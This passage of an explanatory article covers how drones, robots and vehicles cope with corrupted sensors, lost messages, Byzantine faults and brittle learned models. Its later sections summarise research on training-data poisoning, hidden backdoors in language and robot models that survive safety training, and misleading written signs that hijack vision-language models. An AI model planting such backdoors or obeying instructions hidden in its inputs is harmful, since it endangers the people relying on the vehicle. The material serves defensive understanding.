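Here *x* is the state, for example the drone's height and climbing speed. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and *C* gives the correct sensor readings for a given state. The actual readings are *y*, and *e* is what the attacker adds to them, which is zero for every sensor the attacker does not control. The equations leave out the motor commands because their values are known and the computer can subtract their effect.

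A system is *observable* if correct readings over a period of time are enough to work out its whole state. A barometer on its own makes height and climbing speed observable, because two height readings a second apart also give the speed. A sensor that measures only climbing speed can't determine height, because it reads zero whether a drone is hovering at 50 metres or 80 metres, however long the computer waits.

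The theorem covers systems without noise. The computer can recover the state despite any *q* corrupted sensors if and only if the system remains observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed. That is, any two different states must produce different correct readings on more than 2*q* sensors.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that *q* is 1 and that only the barometer and the satellite receiver can distinguish a height of 50 metres from one of 80. The barometer reads 50 and the receiver reads 80. The drone could be at 50 metres with an attacker corrupting the receiver, or at 80 metres with an attacker corrupting the barometer. The readings are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which is true. The same argument works for larger *q*. If at most 2*q* sensors distinguish two states, they can be split into two groups of at most *q*, and the computer cannot tell which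 group is giving false readings.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the computer could not decide between 50 and 80 metres because each height would explain the readings with at most *q* corrupted sensors. Together, the two explanations involve at most 2*q* corrupted sensors. The other sensors are uncorrupted in both, so they would read the same at 50 metres as at 80. But the condition requires more than 2*q* sensors to read differently at the two heights, so this situation cannot arise.

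The number is 2*q*, even though the attacker controls only *q* sensors. Al-Eryani explains that the attacker needs to falsify only half the evidence, because the computer then cannot tell which half is genuine.

The total number of sensors is therefore a poor guide to how many corrupted ones a system can tolerate. A drone with three height sensors and one climbing-speed sensor can tolerate one corrupted sensor, because at least one height sensor remains after any two sensors are removed. A drone with two height sensors and two climbing-speed sensors cannot tolerate any, because removing both height sensors leaves it no way to find its height.

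If the second drone had its take-off height stored, it could use its measured climbing speed to estimate its current height and identify which height sensor was wrong. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that such prior knowledge could narrow the possible states, but their theorem assumes that the system could start in any state. On a real drone, the estimate would become less reliable as small errors in the measured speed built up.

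The number of corrupted sensors that a system with *p* sensors can tolerate is always less than *p*/2, so at most one out of three or four, and two out of five or six. Fawzi and colleagues prove that "almost all" systems reach this maximum, meaning that a system with randomly chosen numbers in *A* and *C* would almost certainly do so. But the numbers for a real vehicle aren't random. For example, a climbing-speed sensor has exactly zero sensitivity to height, and zeros like that can make a vehicle one of the exceptions.

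Designers therefore have to check each design, which can be slow. The straightforward method may have to examine every combination of sensors, and there are about 1,000 combinations for ten sensors and more than a million for twenty. Working out the state in flight is hard for a similar reason. The best possible method finds the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, but its computing time can grow extremely fast with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of suspect sensors, but it may tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than the theorem allows.

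A designer cannot avoid the limit by building a controller that doesn't need to know the state. Fawzi and colleagues show that if any controller can keep the system stable despite the attacked sensors, then it is also possible to estimate the state despite them.

Knowing which sensors are safe helps much more. The theorem assumes that any sensor might be the corrupted one. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile phone network, an attacker can influence measurements from handsets but not those from counters inside the base stations. Three of these trusted counters were enough to determine the network's state on their own, and with them the number of corrupted channels the system could tolerate rose from two to six. For the bridge drone, a height sensor that no outsider could influence would settle the height whatever the other sensors reported. The guarantee would then depend entirely on that sensor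 being trustworthy. Al-Eryani also extends the 2*q* condition to monitors that read corrupted measurements.

### What noise changes

Noise makes real sensors disagree slightly even when nobody attacks them. Mishra and colleagues illustrate the problem with three sensors that measure the same quantity, one of which is controlled by an attacker. If there were no noise, the two uncompromised sensors would give the same reading, and the computer could pick the value that appears twice. But noise makes all three readings differ, so the computer cannot immediately determine whether a gap of one metre comes from noise or an attack.

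Suppose an attacker can corrupt *k* of the *p* sensors. The computer runs a separate Kalman filter for every possible group of *p* − *k* sensors. If one of three sensors may be corrupted, it runs three filters with two sensors each. It then checks whether, on average over a long period, each sensor in a group has stayed as close to the group's estimate as normal noise would allow. It uses the estimate from a group that passes.

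The chosen group may still contain a corrupted sensor. Measuring a single quantity requires at least 2*k* + 1 sensors, so every group has more than *k* members and includes at least one uncorrupted sensor. That sensor would fail the check if the group's estimate were far from the truth. A corrupted sensor can therefore stay in the group only if its values do little harm to the estimate.

Mishra and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, the average squared error is almost certainly no worse than if the attacker had switched off the *k* most useful sensors. No method can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker could switch those sensors off by making them report zero.

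This is a strong result, but it applies to an average over a long period, and a drone five metres from a girder may have only a few seconds. The number of filters also grows quickly, and with twenty sensors, of which an attacker may control five, the computer would need 15,504 filters.

Al-Eryani explains that the condition in the 2*q* theorem is still necessary when there is noise, because two states that produce identical readings remain indistinguishable when noise is added to both. However, the condition is no longer sufficient to identify the true state with certainty. The usual mathematical model of noise allows errors of any size, though large ones are very rare, so no finite set of readings completely rules out the wrong state.

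With noise, designers can often still bound the error. *Resilient State Estimation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Kircher, Bako and colleagues, 2019) constructs an estimator for systems with bounded disturbances and occasional false readings of unlimited size. Under certain conditions, its error does not depend on how extreme the false readings are. The bound depends on how strongly observable the system is, so it is larger when a state barely affects the sensors. Designers can then guarantee the estimated height to within a certain number of metres, rather than exactly as in the noiseless case.

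### Lost messages

Sometimes a measurement does not arrive at all. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out what fraction of measurements a Kalman filter needs to receive when they travel over an unreliable network and each arrives with probability *λ*, independently of the others.

The question matters most when errors grow by themselves. A two-wheeled robot that balances upright is an example, because a small tilt leads to a larger one unless the motors correct it. Suppose that without new measurements the error is multiplied by *a* at each step. When a message is lost, the average squared error is multiplied by *a*² and new disturbances add to it. Losses happen with probability 1 − *λ*, so the average squared error stays finite only if (1 − *λ*)*a*² is less than 1. This gives the critical arrival rate:

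*λ*c = 1 − 1/*a*²

If *a* is 1.2, the critical rate is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 31%. The average squared error stays bounded if more than 31% of the messages arrive, and otherwise grows without limit. The error falls sharply as the arrival rate passes the critical rate. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system whose errors grew by 25% a step, giving a critical rate of 36%. Raising the arrival rate from 30% to 40% reduced the estimation error roughly a thousandfold.

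The formula is exact when the system's state is a single number. For larger systems, applying it to the fastest-growing error gives a lower bound on the critical rate.

The result depends on the assumption that losses are random and independent, which Sinopoli and colleagues say can be improved. Radio losses often come in bursts. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations: Tail Distribution and Critical Value*, later derived critical values for a channel that switches at random between good and bad periods. Fawzi and colleagues object that a model of random losses does not necessarily describe an attacker's behaviour.

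A jammer can cause large errors even when most messages arrive, because it can block many in a row. Suppose the balancing robot should receive 300 messages and the jammer blocks 30 consecutive ones. The arrival rate is 90%, far above the critical 31%, but over those 30 steps the error grows by a factor of 1.2³⁰, or about 237. An error of 0.1 degrees in the estimated tilt therefore becomes about 24 degrees. If messages were lost at random 10% of the time, the chance of losing any particular 30 in a row would be 1 in 10³⁰.

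Designers need a limit on consecutive message losses to deal with a jammer. If the robot can cope with a tenfold increase in the error, and disturbances are negligible, it can miss at most 12 messages in a row. The designers can guarantee its behaviour for outages up to that length, but need another plan for longer ones.

### Agreement among several machines

So far, a single computer has received all the readings. When several computers must reach the same decision, a compromised one can also send conflicting messages to the others. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this as a group of generals who communicate by messenger while some of them may be traitors. Engineers still use the term "Byzantine fault" for a fault that can make a component behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages.

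Lamport and colleagues have one general, the commander, send an order to the others. They require two things:

- All honest recipients follow the same order.
- If the commander is honest, they follow the order the commander sent.

With unsigned messages, the uncompromised machines can be guaranteed to reach agreement despite *f* compromised ones only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total. Tolerating one compromised machine therefore takes four machines, and tolerating two takes seven.

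Three drones at the bridge illustrate why a group of three cannot tolerate one compromised drone. Drone A tells drones B and C whether to stay or leave, and B and C compare what they heard. Suppose A is honest and tells both to leave, but C is compromised and tells B that A said to stay. B must still leave, because A is honest.

Suppose instead that A is compromised. It tells B to leave and C to stay. C honestly reports to B that A's order was to stay. B has received the same messages as before, so it must again leave. C has heard "stay" from A and "leave" from B, so by the same reasoning it must stay. The two honest drones now do different things, and no rule for combining the messages can prevent this.

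A fourth drone solves the problem. A sends its order to B, C and D, which each pass on what they received to the other two and then follow the majority. If only D is compromised, B has two correct copies of the order and one false one. If A is compromised and sends three different orders, B, C and D all end up with the same three orders and can apply the same default, such as leaving.

The general result follows from the case of three machines. Suppose some method allowed 3*f* machines to cope with *f* traitors. Each of three machines could then simulate *f* of them. A single compromised machine would account for only *f* simulated traitors, so the method would let three machines cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also show that approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a time to within ten minutes, needs just as many participants as exact agreement.

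The requirement is higher than for the three height sensors. They could tolerate one corrupted reading because all the readings went to one computer, so a faulty sensor could not send conflicting readings to different computers. The machines must also exchange many extra messages. With seven machines and two traitors, the last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

Digital signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 limit. If A signs its orders, B and C can show each other what they received. If they find A's signature on both "stay" and "leave", they know that A is compromised, because nobody else could have signed those messages. Both then apply the same default. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages allow agreement with any number of traitors, although the problem is trivial with fewer than two honest participants.

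Even with signatures, messages between honest machines must get through, and each machine must be able to notice when an expected message is missing. Detecting a missing message requires roughly synchronised clocks and a known limit on message delays. A jammer who cuts B off from C can violate these conditions without forging anything.

How strong a signature needs to be depends on whether it guards against what Lamport and colleagues call "random malfunction" or "malicious intelligence". To guard against random malfunction, a machine can sign each message by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after dividing by *P*, a large power of two. A broken machine would produce the right signature by chance about once in *P* attempts. An intelligent attacker could work out the secret number, so designers need cryptography. Signed messages also need sequence numbers, or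 an attacker could record a genuine order and send it again later.

### Genuine messages with false content

Agreement guarantees only that all the correctly working machines use the same input. Lamport and colleagues point out that the input may be meaningless if the device that supplies it is faulty. For example, four drones that rely on one spoofed satellite receiver can agree on the wrong height.

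Authentication has the same limitation. A valid signature on a height reading shows that the drone's receiver sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. If the receiver computed the height from a spoofed signal, the height is wrong even though the signature is valid, the receiver's software may be untouched and its secret key may be safe. Signing the satellite signals would make them harder to forge, but genuine signals recorded and replayed late could still give a false position.

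An attacker can also influence a system without making any reading false. In Al-Eryani's example, a phone's owner deliberately creates a poor radio connection and lets the phone report it. The report is accurate, so every cryptographic check passes, but the attacker still influences the network's decisions. Someone could do much the same to the bridge drone by hanging a sheet across its route. The cameras would correctly show an obstacle, and the drone would stop.

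Authentication still helps because it reduces the number of people who can supply false data. An outsider who cannot forge commands has to compromise a device or deceive a sensor instead. Authentication can justify a smaller *q* in the 2*q* theorem, but it does not protect the sensors that an attacker can still reach.

### False reports in robot swarms and shared perception

Recent experiments with groups of robots and vehicles show how these limits work in practice. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) studied swarms that robots can join during a task. The robots estimate what share of a floor is white, and the correct answer is 25%. An older defence accepts only reports within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average.

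That defence coped with robots that joined a healthy swarm and always reported 0%. It failed when half of the original eight robots always reported 0%, because they pulled the average towards zero and the filter then rejected honest newcomers whose reports were too far from it. It also failed against robots that reported 9 points below the current average, just inside the limit. The filter accepted each report, and together they dragged the estimate down. Random errors would rarely stay so close to the limit, but an attacker who knows the rule can do it every time.

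Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with voting. Each robot uses its own method to list suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots cannot vote until they have supplied enough valid estimates. Without this probation, an attacker could create many false identities, known as a Sybil attack, and outvote the honest robots. Such an attack also undermines any guarantee to tolerate *f* traitors, because one attacker can appear as any number of participants.

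Requiring ten valid estimates before a robot could vote worked better than requiring one. The subtler attackers were still harder to find, and they remained at around a third of the swarm. The robots also removed some honest members by mistake, which was more likely because the white tiles were clustered and honest robots saw different parts of the floor. The main results come from simulations, with demonstrations on real robots. No new attackers joined during the last 15 minutes of each run, so the final figures are somewhat favourable.

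*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) presents a method that sets no limit on the number of malicious robots. Each robot uses information about how far it can trust each neighbour. The earlier limits apply when messages are the only evidence, so this method does not contradict them. Its aim is also more modest: to get as close as possible to the result the honest robots would have reached without interference.

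Vehicles that share sensor data to see around corners face a similar problem. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat any vehicle's data as possibly false, including data from the vehicle doing the checking. They assume only that the attacker's budget is too small to compromise every vehicle.

Their defence compares each new picture of the road with the previous one. Successive pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but under attack it rarely exceeded 0.3. At each step the defence divides the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's combined picture. If *k* vehicles are malicious, a randomly chosen group is clean (contains none of them) about once in 2ᵏ tries, so the defence can estimate the number of attackers from the share of clean groups. In a test with five vehicles and one attacker, 49% of the groups were clean, close to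 the expected half. The defence restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack.

Yu and colleagues' method can tolerate a majority of attackers because it relies on the first picture being correct. That picture serves as a reference, like a known take-off height. If an attacker is already active when the vehicles start sharing data, the method has no sound reference. Small changes may also be harder to catch than large ones. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that slightly shifts the reported positions of objects and gets past existing defences. The paper also proposes a new check that examines objects individually.

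Many defences for shared perception treat a vehicle that disagrees with the majority as malicious. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses this rule to discredit an honest vehicle. The attack relies on physical objects designed so that a laser scanner detects them from some directions and misses them from others. One is a hollow structure with parallel panels, which lets the laser pass through from one side and reflects it from another. The targeted vehicle doesn't detect the object, but the vehicles around it do. They all report honestly, and the defence classifies the target as malicious.

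In tests on two driving datasets, the defences flagged or suppressed the honest vehicle in up to 87.76% of scenarios. The attacker sent no false messages and compromised no vehicle, so signatures would not have helped. Preparing the attack required full knowledge of the perception model and the defence, which a real attacker might not have. Liu and colleagues built full-size prototypes and confirmed that real laser scanners responded to them as intended.

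They also propose a partial remedy in which each vehicle marks areas where its own perception is uncertain, and the defence ignores those areas when it assesses trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%. Making the defences less sensitive would also protect honest vehicles, but it would let more subtle false data through. Wrongly excluding an honest member also reduces the number of false ones that the rest can tolerate. With three height sensors, the drone can outvote one corrupted reading, but it cannot do so if it has discarded an honest sensor and has only two left.

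## Why learned models make prediction harder

Voting and state estimation rely on a known limit on the error of a sensor that is working and uncompromised. A manufacturer can state that a working barometer is never wrong by more than two metres, but nobody can give a comparable figure for the bridge drone's obstacle detector. The detector may find a cable in one image and miss the same cable in the next, even without a fault or an attack. Several problems contribute to this, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

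### Learning from examples instead of a specification

Engineers can specify simple software completely. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, gives the example of a controller that runs a ventilation system according to whether the temperature is above or below 70 degrees. A tester can compare the controller with that rule for every reading the sensor can produce. No equivalent rule defines which arrangements of pixels show a cable. Developers instead train a model on thousands of labelled images, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels.

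A model's training examples may fit several rules, and the model can learn a different one from the one its developers intended. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, often do this. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes high-scoring models that still reached for an object after the researchers removed it, and that moved almost identically when meaningless text replaced the instruction. If a soup tin is usually in the same place during training, "pick up the soup" and "reach for that spot" lead to the same movements.

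*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that hiding some or all of the target object from the cameras reduced success by only 4 to 12 percentage points across six models. Putting a different object where the target usually stood lowered success far more, from 97.2% to 22.3% for π0.5 and from 97.0% to 4.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, both widely used models. These models had passed the original test partly by relying on the target's usual position, which that test could not reveal.

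People also recognise cables without a written definition, and engineers can measure behaviour they cannot specify. Valiaveedu suggests dividing a model's input into ranges and estimating a failure rate for each one. This is practical for a temperature, which needs only a few ranges, but images vary in many ways at once. With 22 kinds of disturbance, each either absent or present at one of three strengths, there are 4²², or about 18 trillion, combinations.

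### Uncertainty from noise and from ignorance

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, remains when the input does not determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's shortcomings, such as too little training data. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(*Y*|*x*), the variance of the answer *Y* given the input *x*, and epistemic uncertainty as all remaining uncertainty.

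A blurred camera frame can involve both. Suppose the drone turns quickly, and the motion smears a cable one pixel wide across 15 pixels, which cuts its contrast to a fifteenth. Some frames with a cable now look the same as frames without one. If 20% of the frames that look exactly like this one contain a cable, and *Y* is 1 when there is a cable and 0 when there is not, then

Var(*Y*|*x*) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

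This is uncertainty from noise. No amount of training would tell the detector whether this particular frame contains a cable.

Now suppose the developers trained the detector only on sharp images, and it gives a 2% probability of a cable. The gap between 2% and the correct 20% comes from ignorance. The average squared error of the detector's answer on such frames is

0.16 + (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.1924

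Training on blurred images could remove the second term but not the first. The second term is small, but it could decide whether the drone crashes. If the planner stops the drone whenever the probability of a cable exceeds 10%, a correct estimate of 20% would trigger a stop, but this detector's estimate is too low to do so.

Gruber and colleagues point out that the boundary between ignorance and noise depends on which measurements the model receives. A die roll looks random to someone who sees only the die, but the result could be calculated from measurements of its starting position and every rotation. Similarly, a laser scanner might settle whether there is a cable in the blurred frame, because *x* would then include the scanner's reading as well as the image. Designers can reduce ignorance with more training data, but noise calls for another sensor, a second look or slower flight.

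### Test results under changed conditions

A test score estimates future performance only if the future inputs resemble the test inputs. Recent experiments with robot models show that a mismatch between the two, called distribution shift, can have large effects on performance.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models after changing one of seven things: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the noise in the images. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the original tasks, 92.4% with new backgrounds and 85.8% with new lighting, but only 59.7% with new viewpoints and 37.2% from new starting poses. Another model, UniVLA, fell from 95.2% to 4.3% when the viewpoint changed. Some of the changes, which the paper calls modest, moved the camera up to twice as far from the scene.

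Rewording the instructions had surprisingly little effect. OpenVLA-OFT coped with new wording mainly because it made little use of the words. It did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks when the instruction was deleted, and its success dropped almost to zero when it was asked for a different object in the same scene.

Researchers published several further tests in autumn 2026. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models 93,800 times in simulation with 22 disturbances, including blur, typing errors, delayed commands and noisy joint sensors. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 models, making some changes before a task and others during it. *LIBERO-VPro* focused on cameras that were blocked, frozen or inconsistent with each other. The results are not directly comparable because the models and disturbances differ.

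| Test | Models | Success on the original tasks | Average success with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 10 | 76.5–97.6% | 15.6–69.6% |
| *LIBERO-VPro* | 6 | 92.5–98.8% | 56.4–67.3% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes before the task | 17 | 63.8–98.5% | 33.9–71.2% |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes during the task | 17 | 63.8–98.5% | 35.3–81.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 | 79.0–97.0% | 39.7–62.7% |

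Nearly all of these runs were simulated, but *LIBERO-VPro* also includes 200 runs on a real robot arm with one fixed camera and one on its wrist. With both cameras working, π0.5 succeeded in all ten attempts at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. With the fixed camera blacked out, it failed all ten. When the fixed camera's images were delayed by one planning cycle, it succeeded in only two of ten attempts at that task but in all ten at a simpler one, moving an object across the table. Ten attempts per condition is a small sample, but the largest effects are too large to be due to chance.

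Results for single changes are also a poor guide to combinations. In one case from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time with one change and 92.5% with another. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed about 65% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other models scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the same combination. The test used eight tasks and all five scores are close to one in eight, so this pair of changes may have made most of the tasks exceptionally hard.

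### Larger models and more varied training data

The strongest objection to this evidence is that newer models handle unfamiliar conditions much better. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) describes a robot model whose developers varied the amount of training on 10,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained every version on the same LIBERO demonstrations. Without the recordings, the model scored 94.7% on the original LIBERO tasks and 57.2% on the LIBERO-Plus variations. After one full pass through them, it scored 99.0% and 93.7%. The model had not trained on the variations, so the higher LIBERO-Plus score reflects a real gain in handling unfamiliar conditions. Most of this gain did not show up in the original test, where the score had already reached 98.3% at the first checkpoint.

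The variety of the data seems to matter more than the size of the model. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that a model with 5.6 billion parameters scored 80.5% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below one with 2 billion. Training on the relevant kind of variation helps most. According to *ZimaBlue* (2026), training another model on LIBERO-Plus training data raised its success rate under new viewpoints from 58.1% to 95.4%.

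Training a model to handle one set of changes does not always help it handle others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success under new viewpoints rose by 37 points, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* later tested the same version on its own set of changes. The version with the extra training scored 59.2%, and two versions without it scored 58.9% and 59.3%.

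π0.5 shows the same dependence on the choice of test. It scored about 85% on LIBERO-Plus, but 66.7% on the changes that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* made before a task and 62.7% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A designer could not have predicted the last two figures from the first. Nor does success on the original tasks give a reliable ranking. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that the model with the best average under disturbance, at 85.3%, ranked below several others on undisturbed tasks.

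More varied training therefore weakens the claim that learned models always degrade badly, but their failures remain hard to predict. A model that succeeds in 93.7% of changed conditions still fails in about one in sixteen, and which ones cannot be predicted from the average. If the drone's developers train it on images with netting, rain and low sun, they can expect better results in those conditions, but they would still need to test it with wet scaffolding at dusk.

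### Missing cameras and laser scanners

Driverless cars often combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. A learned model that combines the two may depend on having both, even though two different sensors ought to provide redundancy. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BEVFusion, a network that merges camera and lidar data into a view from above. The test used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

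BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 without the cameras and 1.1 without lidar. The low score without lidar was not due to a lack of information in the camera images, because DETR3D, a detector designed for cameras alone, scores 34.9 on the same dataset. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) reports this DETR3D score and also finds that six networks for combining cameras and lidar scored between 0.0 and 0.2 without lidar. A designer who counted the sensors and assumed that either could replace the other would have greatly overestimated how well these networks perform without lidar.

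Developers can reduce the problem by training networks to handle missing sensors. Essl and colleagues trained a modified network on a mixture of scenes with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone. Its score rose to 20.0 without lidar and to 64.5 without cameras. The 2025 paper introduces a network called MoME, which has separate parts for camera data, lidar data and both together, and another learned component that chooses among them for each possible object. MoME scored 71.2 with both sensors working, 42.5 without lidar and 63.6 without cameras.

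These remedies work best for failures the developers anticipated. In heavy simulated fog, BEVFusion's score on a broader detection measure fell from 70.3 to 34.5. Essl and colleagues' modified network scored only 35.7 in the same fog, because a camera in fog still sends images. MoME lost about 20 points when the lidar covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car.

### Small changes in the input

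Engineers cannot, in general, safely interpolate between tests of a learned model, because a slightly different input can produce a very different output. They can do so for many physical systems. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine.

*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows that a driving model can fail suddenly as its camera image degrades. As the researchers increased the blur in one scene, the model's planning score fell gradually from 94.4 to 86.4 out of 100. When they then raised the blur radius from five to six, the model planned a path that left the drivable area. A second model stayed above 91 throughout. The researchers selected this scene because it showed a sudden failure, so it does not indicate how common such failures are.

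Chen and colleagues' results are more representative because they used 200 runs for each setting. They added one irrelevant clause to each instruction without changing the original wording. Five of the seven models kept roughly 60% to 73% of the success rate they had with unaltered instructions, but OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5% and AVA-VLA 1.6%. The effects of motion blur varied just as much. π0.5 kept 67.0% of its undisturbed success rate with a 5-pixel smear, 35.6% with 9 pixels and 0.5% with 15 pixels, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three lengths. Tests of π0.5 in mild blur alone would have been a poor guide to its behaviour in strong blur.

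Attackers can search for the input changes that do the most damage. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. The change may be too small for a person to notice.

Mathematical guarantees against small changes to an input exist. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a model classify many noisy copies of an image and took the most common answer. They could then prove that no change to the image below a certain total size would alter that answer. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave correct and provably stable answers for 49% of images when the total change was below 0.5.

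That is a true bound of the kind designers want, but it covers only very small changes to the image. On a typical 224 by 224 pixel image, a total change of 0.5 spread evenly shifts each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A sticker on a girder or a drop of rain on the lens changes the image far more.

### Confidence under distribution shift

Unexpected errors would be easier to handle if the model reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong. Unfortunately, confidence can rise as an input becomes less familiar. Suppose a very simple detector adds up weighted features of an image into a score *s*, and reports its confidence that there is a cable as

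1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. If unusual lighting doubles every feature, the score doubles to 4 and the confidence rises to 98%, although the image now looks less like the training data. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proved that a common type of neural network behaves similarly for inputs far enough from its training data.

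*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig et al., 2019) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on increasingly blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted test images. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, got worse. Temperature scaling, a popular method that corrects a model's confidence using extra data similar to the training set, worked well on images like those in the training set but poorly on distorted ones. Averaging several separately trained networks degraded least.

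*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some newer image classifiers were more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones, and that their calibration degraded less under distribution shift. The 2019 results are therefore too pessimistic for some current models. However, better average calibration does not ensure that a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, as the recent tests of software agents showed.

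Comparing confidence between models is also risky. Before adopting a learned component to choose among the network's parts, the MoME developers tried selecting whichever part reported the highest confidence. With all sensors working, this method scored 33.4, compared with 70.3 for an ordinary combined network. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* attributes the low score to the parts being trained separately and their confidence scores having different meanings. For the same reason, a drone that always uses its most confident detector may often use the wrong one.

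### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can influence a model's training can make it fail on demand. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds misleading examples to the training data. They may do this to install a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a compromised detector for American road signs. The detector performed about as well as a clean one on ordinary signs, but mistook more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker for speed-limit signs. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) showed the same weakness in vision-language-action models, which control robots. Triggers installed in these models disrupted the robot nearly every time, but had little effect on its performance when the trigger was absent.

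Ordinary tests miss such a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. A drone operator could test the obstacle detector on 100,000 photographs of bridges and get excellent results, and the detector could still ignore any cable with a certain mark beside it. More thorough testing may not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that some backdoors cannot be detected from a model's outputs. Even a tester who had the clean model for comparison could not feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs.

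*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This is a reason not to rely on large training sets to dilute the poison. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and image models may differ.

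Developers can check where their data came from, restrict who can change it, and retrain a suspect model on clean examples, but retraining is unreliable. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models.

Defenders have a better chance of predicting misbehaviour if they can read a model's internal signals. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) could almost always tell from those signals when one of these backdoored models was about to misbehave. They caution that backdoors inserted for research may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises in other ways. A company that buys a finished obstacle detector and can only submit images to it could not use this method.

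### Instructions hidden in the scene

Some models can read text in images, which gives attackers another way to influence them. An early example is CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures with descriptions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

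The consequences are more serious when the model controls a vehicle. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with misleading commands in scenes that vision-language models were processing for drones and driverless cars. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving system and 68.1% against a system that chooses where a drone should land. The attack also worked on a small robotic car. These percentages are the best results with signs refined in advance, so an improvised sign would probably succeed less often.

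Like the sheet hung across the drone's route, the sign is real and the camera shows it correctly. The model is vulnerable because it processes its operator's instructions and the words in the image together, with no firm boundary between them. Developers can train the model to disregard commands in images, or they can remove text from images before the model processes them. Neither is a complete solution, because a drone at a bridge may need to obey a real sign that says "Danger: live cables".

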